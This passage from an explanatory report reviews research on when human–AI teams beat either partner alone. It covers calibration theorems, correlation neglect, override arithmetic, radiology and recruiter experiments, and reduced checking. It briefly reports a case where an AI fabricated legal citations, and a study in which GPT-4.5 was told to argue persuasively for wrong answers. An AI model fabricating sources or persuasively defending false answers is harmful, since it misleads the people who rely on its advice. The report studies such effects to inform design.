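Even the successful pair does worse than the person alone on type B, with an error of 0.46 instead of 0.35. If A and B were two groups of patients, the AI would lower the average error but make diagnoses less accurate for group B. Donahue and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem.

Their assumption also implies that if the AI is at least as good as the person on every type of case, the pair can't beat it, because the pair's error on each type can't be lower than the AI's. This is compatible with the experiment on two people, where the less sensitive person could be worse at every contrast level and still help, because contrast levels divide the cases less finely. At any contrast level, the weaker person gets some trials right that the stronger one gets wrong, and confidence gives the pair a clue about which ones. A person can therefore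 still help an AI that is better on average in every recognisable category, as long as something about the individual case shows when the person is right.

### Why good confidence is not enough

Even when both partners' confidence is accurate, working together isn't guaranteed to be safe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for calibrated forecasters, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases they rate as 70% likely turn out to be positive. They considered fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated forecasts into a yes or no, such as averaging the forecasts or following the most confident forecaster. They called a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster. The only rules that meet even this low standard always follow the same forecaster, except when another is completely certain.

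The following 200 cases show how this can happen:

| AI's forecast of "yes" | Person's forecast of "yes" | Cases | Actually "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

In this example, both partners are calibrated. The AI forecasts a 90% chance of a positive in 100 cases, of which 90 are positive, and a 40% chance in the other 100, of which 40 are positive. The same is true of the person. Each would get 150 of the 200 cases right alone, or 75%. When they disagree, averaging their forecasts and following the more confident partner both give "yes", which is always wrong in this example. The pair therefore gets only 140 right, or 70%.

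Someone with a record of past disagreements would notice the pattern and answer "no" to all 20, getting 160 right, or 80%. So the two partners can do better together than either could alone, but their forecasts aren't enough to work out how. A forecast that is right 90% of the time overall may be much less reliable when the other partner disagrees.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that allow other methods to succeed. One is that the partners' errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is having data on how the partners' answers relate to each other and to the outcomes. Yáñez and colleagues had such data, as did Steyvers and colleagues, and so do systems that learn when to hand a case to a person. Most people who use an AI at work don't have it.

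The theorem also allows for a partner who steps in only when certain. If a calibrated forecaster is completely certain, the other's opinion can't change the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one partner the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious errors. The guarantee doesn't hold at 95% confidence. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that would fail on these 200 cases may still do well on most real tasks.

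### When the person and the AI share information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how the effect of a person's mistakes in weighing advice changes as the AI improves, for numerical estimates. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the price of a house, and both already know how prices in the area vary. The model expresses uncertainty as precision, which is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty. The general knowledge about the area has precision τ₀, the person's information about the house has precision τ_H, and the AI's has precision τ_A.

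Precisions from independent sources add, so the average squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. (Precision corresponds to the square of sensitivity in the experiment on pairs of people, so adding precisions is the same as ideal weighting there.) But the person's information and the AI's may not be independent, since both may have the floor area and the year of construction. The information overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

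The person in the model knows how precise both sources are but treats them as independent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several settings, including radiology. The person weights each source by its precision, so the final estimate is

(τ₀ × area average + τ_H × person's estimate + τ_A × AI's estimate) / T, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The average squared error of this estimate is

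1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the error would be without overlap. The second arises because errors in the shared information enter the estimate twice and reinforce each other. For example, if both partners rely on the same wrong floor area, the person takes their agreement as confirmation.

Set τ₀ and τ_H to 1, and let the overlap be 0.45. If the AI's precision is 1.2, T is 3.2 and the pair's error is 0.3125 + 0.1055, or about 0.42. The table compares this with other levels of AI precision and with a person who allows for the overlap correctly:

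| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Pair with correlation neglect | Pair with ideal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

When the AI's precision is 1.2, it is more accurate than the person, but the pair is more accurate than either alone. Above a precision of about 1.55, the AI alone is more accurate than the pair. At 2.0, the pair is still more accurate than the person, but its error is 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the AI alone. If prices in the area have a standard deviation of $50,000, these errors correspond to typical mistakes of about $30,000 for the pair and $29,000 for the AI, so the loss from involving the person is small.

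The general condition for the pair to beat the person alone is

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does more harm through double counting than good through new information. The pair beats the AI alone if

2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) < τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)

With an overlap of 0.45 and the other two precisions at 1, this simplifies to 0.9τ_A² − 0.1τ_A < 2, which gives the switch at 1.55. Together, the two conditions divide the levels of AI precision into ranges. Amin and colleagues call them impairment (the person should work alone), complementarity (the pair does best) and automation (the AI should work alone):

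| Overlap | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

The middle range disappears once the overlap reaches ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 here. Above that, collaboration can break down in both senses at once. For example, with an overlap of 0.85 and an AI precision of 1.1, the error is 0.48 for the AI alone, 0.50 for the person alone and 0.52 for the pair, so the AI's advice makes the person less accurate even though the AI is more accurate than the person.

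In the model, advice does that harm when the AI is too weak to make up for what people count twice, not because the capability gap is large. For a given overlap, the first condition becomes easier to meet as the AI improves. When the overlap is below one half, a better AI always lowers the pair's error, even after the AI alone has become more accurate than the pair.

The model also explains why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing an AI assistant. Amin and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI systems to predict what people miss. Consistent with this advice, Hemmer and colleagues' specially trained image classifier helped people much more than the ordinary one, though it was no more accurate.

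New information can even be worth more when combined with what a person already knows than it would be on its own. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one judgment is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both are positive, the chance is 83.1%.

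### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, because the AI alone will eventually do better than both the person and the pair. This conclusion assumes "stagnant human use of AI". The person in the model never learns that the AI's information overlaps with their own, however many houses the two value together. Training, or an interface that separates new information from what the person already knows, would delay the switch to automation. If the person weighted everything ideally, the switch would never happen as long as they knew something the AI didn't.

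However, ideal weighting helps less than this suggests when the AI is much more precise than the person. At an AI precision of 1.2, it would give an error of 0.403, well below the AI's own 0.455. At 2.0, it would give 0.331 against the AI's 0.333, an improvement too small to justify involving the person. The gain is so small because the AI at that point has most of the person's information. With an overlap of 0.45 and a precision of 2, it shares 0.9 of the person's 1 unit of precision. A person who neglects the overlap gives their own estimate a weight of 25%, while the ideal weight is about 6%, so learning to use the AI better would mostly mean learning to follow it.

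The model's own account of overlap provides a stronger objection to inevitability. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, because the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of accessible information, and the person knows about the same share of whatever it draws. If so, the AI's precision can't grow forever. With an overlap of 0.45, a precision above about 2.2 would mean that the AI and the person have more information in common than the person has in total.

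The limit is lower if the person knows things that are not in the pool. If the AI could access only half of what the person knows, it would exhaust its pool at a precision of about 1.1, before reaching the switch at 1.55. The pair's error would be 0.42 against the AI's 0.47, so the pair would stay ahead even though the person still double-counts. With these numbers, the AI needs access to about 70% of the person's information to reach the switch. In the model, automation is therefore inevitable only if people never learn to weigh the AI's advice and the AI can access enough of what they know.

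Both conditions could change. Amin and colleagues note that new sensors or new types of data would enlarge the pool. In the house-price experiment, the photograph gave people an advantage only because the AI couldn't see it, and an AI that can read images could remove that advantage. Amin and colleagues name measuring the overlap for real tasks as a next step. Nobody has done this yet, so the thresholds can't yet predict when the AI will do better alone at a particular job.

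## How people weigh advice from a more capable AI

Many people who work with an AI either accept its answer or override it, rather than averaging its estimate with their own. Their overrides improve the results only if they correct more answers than they spoil. A better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so someone who reviews as carefully as before can start making the results worse.

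### The override rule

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a. The person reviewing its answers catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. The pair's accuracy is then

a + c(1 − a) − fa

The pair does better than the AI alone only if

a < c/(c + f)

As an illustration, take a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. The limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same reviewer fares with different AIs:

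| AI alone | Errors corrected (points) | Right answers spoiled (points) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +10.0 | −4.0 | 86.0% |
| 90% | +5.0 | −4.5 | 90.5% |
| 95% | +2.5 | −4.8 | 92.8% |
| 98% | +1.0 | −4.9 | 94.1% |

The pair still gets better as the AI improves, but above the limit the AI would do better alone. At 98% accuracy, the AI gives 49 correct answers for every error, so a reviewer who catches half the errors still lowers accuracy overall if they override more than about 1% of the correct answers.

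The person in the worked example from the first section overrode 4 of the AI's 15 errors and 9 of its 85 correct answers. At those rates, overrides improve accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is below a limit of about 72%, and this AI's was 85%.

The limit stays the same if people override less often but c and f fall in proportion. A reviewer who halves both rates in the table's last row gets 96.1% instead of 94.1%, which is still below the AI's 98%. To keep improving on a better AI's accuracy, people have to stop overriding its correct answers while still catching its errors.

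The rule also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the errors the reviewer catches are each ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the limit in the example rises from 91% to 99%.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People follow an AI more when they believe it is accurate. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and didn't tell others its accuracy. They had built models with these accuracies on other data, but used 40 cases on which all the models made the same predictions, so any difference in how often people switched came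 from the stated accuracy.

Participants who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Halfway through, all participants learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before this feedback and only 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, though the researchers caution that higher stakes might.

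Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed, and people mostly believed what they had seen over what they had read. In one, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, then made identical predictions for everyone. Its early accuracy affected how often the 1,042 participants switched in the second half, whether the researchers had described the model as 50% or 90% accurate. In the other, describing a model as 90% rather than 60% accurate gave it no detectable advantage when it had got only 55% right.

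But someone who reads "95%" and switches more often will probably accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

People may also misread an AI's stated accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trying to detect deception trusted a machine's predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even if it was only 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of the increase in trust.

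Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with no information about a model's accuracy relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on cases where they felt confident. This is a reasonable way to spot a very poor model, but it works badly when the model is much better than the user, because the user trusts the model less when it correctly disagrees with their confident mistakes.

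### Language models with and without feedback

A language model can argue for its answer, which might make its reliability easier or harder to judge. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with students. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and got 49% right in the first experiment. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model from early 2025, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. For each student, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

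The table gives the share of students who ended the fifth conversation agreeing with the assistant. In the first two experiments, the student had been unsure about the last question, and the assistant was right roughly half the time. In the third, the student had been confident and correct, so the assistant was always wrong.

| Last question | Feedback after each answer | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
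|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, but without feedback the assistant's record made no significant difference to their reliance. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors than the others, but this didn't change how often they followed it. Reliance started high and fell when students learned of errors, so students were willing to rely on the assistant before they had evidence that it was accurate.

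These conditions are extreme, since everyday assistants aren't usually instructed to defend a false answer. Jones and colleagues also estimated that about 40% of students in the first experiment would have switched on the last question by chance, because they were so unsure. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over to ordinary use, because people often ask a language model about things they can't check and may never find out how good its advice was.

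The students did have some ability to tell good advice from bad. The first conversation was always about a question they had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with them, they rejected its advice 43% of the time if it was wrong and 16% if it was right (pooling the first two experiments). The override rule also works for disagreements alone. At these rates, the students' judgment would improve on the assistant's as long as the assistant was right in fewer than 73% of disagreements (0.43/(0.43 + 0.16)).

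If an AI is right in a large enough share of its disagreements with a person, it does better alone than the person does with its advice. For people who can't tell right advice from wrong, that share is anything above 50%. On the questions that students were unsure about, they accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice. A much stronger AI would exceed the 50% limit. If a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements.

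### A stronger AI in the hands of radiologists

Radiologists have more expertise to add to an AI's advice than students answering puzzles do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists assessing chest X-rays from past patients, with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to give a probability for each abnormality. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

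The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by how well each ranked cases with an abnormality above cases without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments scored 0.88. The radiologists' assessments therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, and radiologists who made ideal use of the predictions would have outperformed the AI alone.

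In practice, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The researchers had shown them research in which the AI matched or beat specialists, and only 16% considered it inaccurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present:

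final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The ideal estimate is then 80%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at only 38%.

But under-weighting alone can't explain the result. A radiologist who made only this mistake would move in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI could never make them worse. The harm came from correlation neglect. The AI and the radiologists were reading the same X-ray, and the radiologists counted the shared information twice. When the researchers sorted the assessments by how this error should affect them, the AI's predictions improved the 25% where they expected a clear benefit and worsened the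 other 75% by a smaller amount, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but in those cases the AI was even more accurate on its own. When it was uncertain, the radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. This pattern fits the override rule if the rule is applied separately to each kind of case, because the AI leaves few errors to catch when it is confident and many when it is uncertain.

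Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose assigning each scan either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Even when chosen to minimize the rate of costly mistakes, this arrangement would save $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every scan.

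The proposal is a calculation from the experiment's data, and the study did not test it in a hospital. Radiologists who know they only get the cases the AI found difficult may read them differently. The case for separation also depends on radiologists' mistakes being hard to correct. If they learned to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, the same calculation would send many more patients to a radiologist with AI assistance. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests reducing the overlap instead, as Amin and colleagues do, even if this makes the AI slightly weaker.

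### Wrong advice at every level of experience

Another radiology experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It studied automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were wrong, and these lowered the accuracy of inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists alike.

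Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were correct in 82% of cases with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

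The figures allow a rough use of the override rule if c counts only the errors that a radiologist replaced with the correct category. For the experienced group, c is 0.455 and f is 0.18, which gives a limit of about 72%. For the inexperienced group, the limit is below 50%. If these radiologists behaved the same way with a real AI that was right 80% of the time, even the experienced group's final readings would be less accurate than the AI's own.

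The results of Agarwal and colleagues and of Dratsch and colleagues are compatible. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still make some errors by following it, because even a small weight can change a close decision. The radiologists also saw different kinds of advice. Dratsch's saw a suggested category, while Agarwal's saw a probability from CheXpert, which made it easier to move only partway toward the AI's assessment. In a Radiological Society of North America news item, Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. That may help, but Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities and still did worse when the AI was uncertain.

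An AI's mistakes may be most dangerous when it wrongly finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that mammogram readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. The readers also spent less time on those cases, an example of the reduced checking covered in the next section.

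### When a better model makes the team worse

Someone who works with the same AI for a long time may learn where it fails, and so when to override it. This can make them a very good reviewer, but their knowledge goes out of date if an update changes which cases the AI gets wrong.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI to predict which of 1,000 patients will need to return to hospital. The numbers are again invented. The AI is wrong about all 100 patients with kidney disease and right about the other 900. The doctor knows this, so she decides the kidney cases herself, gets 80 of them right and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. An update then fixes the kidney cases but introduces 50 errors among the other patients:

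| Version | AI alone | Kidney patients right (of 100) | Other patients right (of 900) | Doctor and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 80 | 900 | 98% |
| After the update | 95% | 80 | 850 | 93% |

Before the update, the doctor caught 80% of the AI's errors without changing any of its correct answers. The update halved the AI's errors, but she now catches none of them. She accepts the AI's answers where it sometimes fails and overrides it where it is always right, so the pair makes more than three times as many errors as before.

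A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would see an improvement from 90% to 95% and miss the new errors. They would have to compare the two versions case by case to count those errors. They could then warn users about those cases, or accept a slightly less accurate model whose errors still occur where users expect them.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment shows how trust can carry over in this way, although it didn't involve an update. The assistant was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. Of the students who had received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% of those who had received none. The students with feedback had learned, correctly, that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

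The doctor's loss would be temporary if she noticed the new errors. Whether she does depends on how soon she learns what happened to her patients. After an update to a very accurate AI, the errors may be especially hard to learn because they are rare, and she would need many cases to see where they occur.

### Judging one's own ability against the AI's

To weigh an AI's advice well, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time will see little reason to defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time.

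*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. It also describes work by Ma and colleagues, who found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally and got better joint results. Radiologists show a similar pattern. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who gained from the AI. But a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among those who were better at judging their own accuracy.

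People with too little confidence make the opposite mistake and accept advice they could have recognised as wrong. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes predicting when a person's confidence is too high or too low for a particular decision, and adjusting it before they decide. Uniformly raising or lowering people's confidence would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

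Learning that an AI has outperformed them doesn't necessarily discourage people from using it. In a study by Yin and colleagues, participants saw their own score beside the model's halfway through. An exploratory analysis found that they tended to trust the model more afterwards if it had beaten them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. But in earlier experiments that Yin and colleagues describe, people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than they were. The results may differ because participants in Yin and colleagues' study saw only total scores and never saw a particular prediction fail.

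Using an AI can also change people's confidence in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, 2025) found that people asked for advice more when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In a second study, randomly assigning people to receive advice increased their confidence in both themselves and the AI. Those whose answers resembled the AI's more closely also gained more confidence in themselves. If people take credit for what the AI contributed, working with a better AI could make it harder for them to see how much more capable it is than they are.

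In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI made people almost entirely unwilling to say they didn't know, although its advice was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, the AI made them much more confident and much less accurate. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but were less inclined to.

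## Why people put in less effort as the AI improves

People accept wrong advice either because they misjudge it or because they never examine it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) discusses the 2023 court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer submitted AI-fabricated citations to a US federal court. He could have caught the problem by looking the cases up, without any better legal judgment.

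Someone who accepts every AI answer without checking it corrects no errors and replaces no right answers with wrong ones, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. When the AI is stronger than the person, this is more accurate than many people manage when they review its answers. But someone who doesn't check also misses the errors a careful reviewer would have caught.

### When a check is worth making

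Suppose an accountant reviews invoices that an AI has filled in. Checking an invoice takes $5 worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $200. The value of a check is then the chance of an error × 0.8 × $200. The numbers are invented:

| AI's error rate | Value of a check | Worth $5? | Wrong invoices sent out | Cost per invoice (checks and errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
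| 10% | $16.00 | Yes | 2.0% | $9.00 |
| 4% | $6.40 | Yes | 0.8% | $6.60 |
| 2% | $3.20 | No | 2.0% | $4.00 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | No | 0.5% | $1.00 |

Checking saves the firm money only while the AI gets more than about 3% of invoices wrong. When its error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the accountant sensibly stops checking, and the share of invoices sent out with errors rises from 0.8% to 2%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on checks than it loses on the extra errors. A rise in errors after an AI improves therefore does not by itself show that anyone is being careless.

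Checking less becomes a problem when the person checking bears little of the cost of an error. If a missed error costs the accountant only $50, checking stops being worth $5 to them once the error rate drops below 12.5%, although the firm would want them to keep checking until it falls to about 3%. People may also misjudge the error rate. An accountant who believes it is 2% when it is 10% will skip checks worth $16 each.

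AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing a program, can also make each check more expensive because there is more work to read. If a check cost $40 instead of $5, it would be worthwhile only at error rates above 25%.

### From control rooms to coding assistants

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers had automated most of the work because the machine was more reliable than the operator, but they left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep watching for long for something that rarely happens. This goes further than the accountant's calculation, because people may miss rare errors even when looking for them is worth the effort.

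A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, found that more automation improved performance in routine operation but worsened it when the automation failed. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often failures occur and how much harm they do. Training may not solve the problem. Qi and Wang cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and process control and found that even trained experts relied too much on automated aids.

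People can misjudge how much a coding assistant helps them, even after using it. Qi and Wang describe a randomised trial from 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time. Today's coding agents are far more capable than the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to them. The misjudgment is more relevant here, because someone who can't tell how much an AI helps is unlikely to choose the right amount of checking. But these results are about speed, so they aren't evidence that the programmers checked the AI's code less carefully.

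For agents, Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 experiment by Ali Merali in which larger language models raised productivity less on multi-step tasks than on simpler analytical ones. This could be partly because people checked the AI's work less, but it could also be because the multi-step tasks were harder.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua directly tested whether a better AI makes people put in less effort. He starts from a simple model in which a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort finding out the truth. The recruiter investigates only when the assessment leaves enough doubt, which happens less often with a more precise AI. The recruiter makes no mistakes at either extreme, investigating everyone when the AI is useless and nobody when it is perfect. Between those extremes, the recruiter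 sometimes follows a wrong assessment, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters clicked to reveal parts of each application and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate.

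He randomly assigned them to work without an AI or with one of three algorithms, and told them how accurate theirs was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they reviewed 32 without it. The table gives his estimates for those 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Recruiter's accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
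| None | 20.2 seconds | – | 72.3% | – |
| Worse | 30.2 seconds | 53% | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better | 18.8 seconds | 74% | 74.4% | 85% |
| Perfect | 18.8 seconds | 85% | 84.8% | 100% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The experiment therefore shows that the worse AI made people work harder, but gives little evidence that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

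The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a 10-point score that also counted their confidence, but that difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua attributes the worse AI's advantage to the more experienced recruiters, but the estimates for the two experience groups are too imprecise to establish that.

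The figures for following the AI also look odd. If recruiters with the worse AI matched its yes-or-no answer only 53% of the time and still got 75.4% right, they must have overridden about 95% of its errors. People who got 72% right unaided are unlikely to have managed that, so "following" may mean something stricter here than giving the same answer.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have done best by leaving the decisions to it, since it was right 85% of the time on its own. By this report's measure, synergy was about zero with the worse AI and −11 points with the better one. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. Dell'Acqua's model can't produce negative synergy, because it assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right.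 In the experiment, recruiters who spent 50% longer than the group without an AI still got a quarter of their decisions wrong.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", among other differences in wording, so the recruiters may have reacted to the praise rather than the stated accuracy. He also quotes a popular account from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The estimates in the table suggest their decisions were slightly better.

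### How overestimating an AI can lower output

The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, but Qi and Wang model workers who have to guess, and who can use the time they save on one project to take on another. The worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result and tries to fix it if it is wrong.

The AI's scale, s, stands for the size of the model and the computing power behind it, measured on a logarithmic scale. How well scale turns into success on this kind of work is α, and the AI's attempt succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). If it fails, a worker who spends t hours on review fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project fails only if both fail, so it succeeds with probability

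1 − e^(−αs − t)

With a set-up time of t₀ hours, a worker with H hours available can take on H/(t₀ + t) projects. The expected number of successful ones is

H × (1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t₀ + t)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best amount of review, t, satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t). It falls as the AI improves, and is zero when αs is at least ln(1 + t₀).

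Workers can usually find out which version of a model they are using, so Qi and Wang assume that they know s. But α depends on the task, and workers choose t according to what they believe it to be. The table works this out for 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour. One worker knows the true α, one believes that it is twice as high, and one believes that it is half as high:

| AI's success rate without review | Successes with an accurate belief | Successes when overestimating | Successes when underestimating |
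|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
| 75% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

When the AI succeeds 30% of the time, the worker with an accurate belief reviews each project for 36 minutes and takes on 63 projects, of which 38.5 succeed on average. The worker who overestimates the AI thinks it succeeds 51% of the time, so they skip review and take on 100 projects, but only 30 succeed. This worker had more successes with the weaker AI and would have more with no AI. The worker who underestimates the AI spends 53 minutes reviewing each of 53 projects and ends up less than one success short of the best possible result.

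A larger model makes workers cut their review time whether they overestimate or underestimate the AI. A worker who overestimates it was already reviewing too little, so cutting further does harm that can outweigh the benefit of the better model. The cut helps a worker who underestimates the AI, because that worker was reviewing too much. Their output never falls as the AI scales up, although for most of the range it rises more slowly than it could.

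Output falls only if the worker overestimates the AI by enough, and only over a middle range of AI capability. Once the AI is good enough that skipping review is the right choice (a success rate of 50% in this example), overestimating it does no further harm. In the model, the harm therefore comes from workers mistaking a mediocre AI for a good one, and it disappears when the capability gap is very large.

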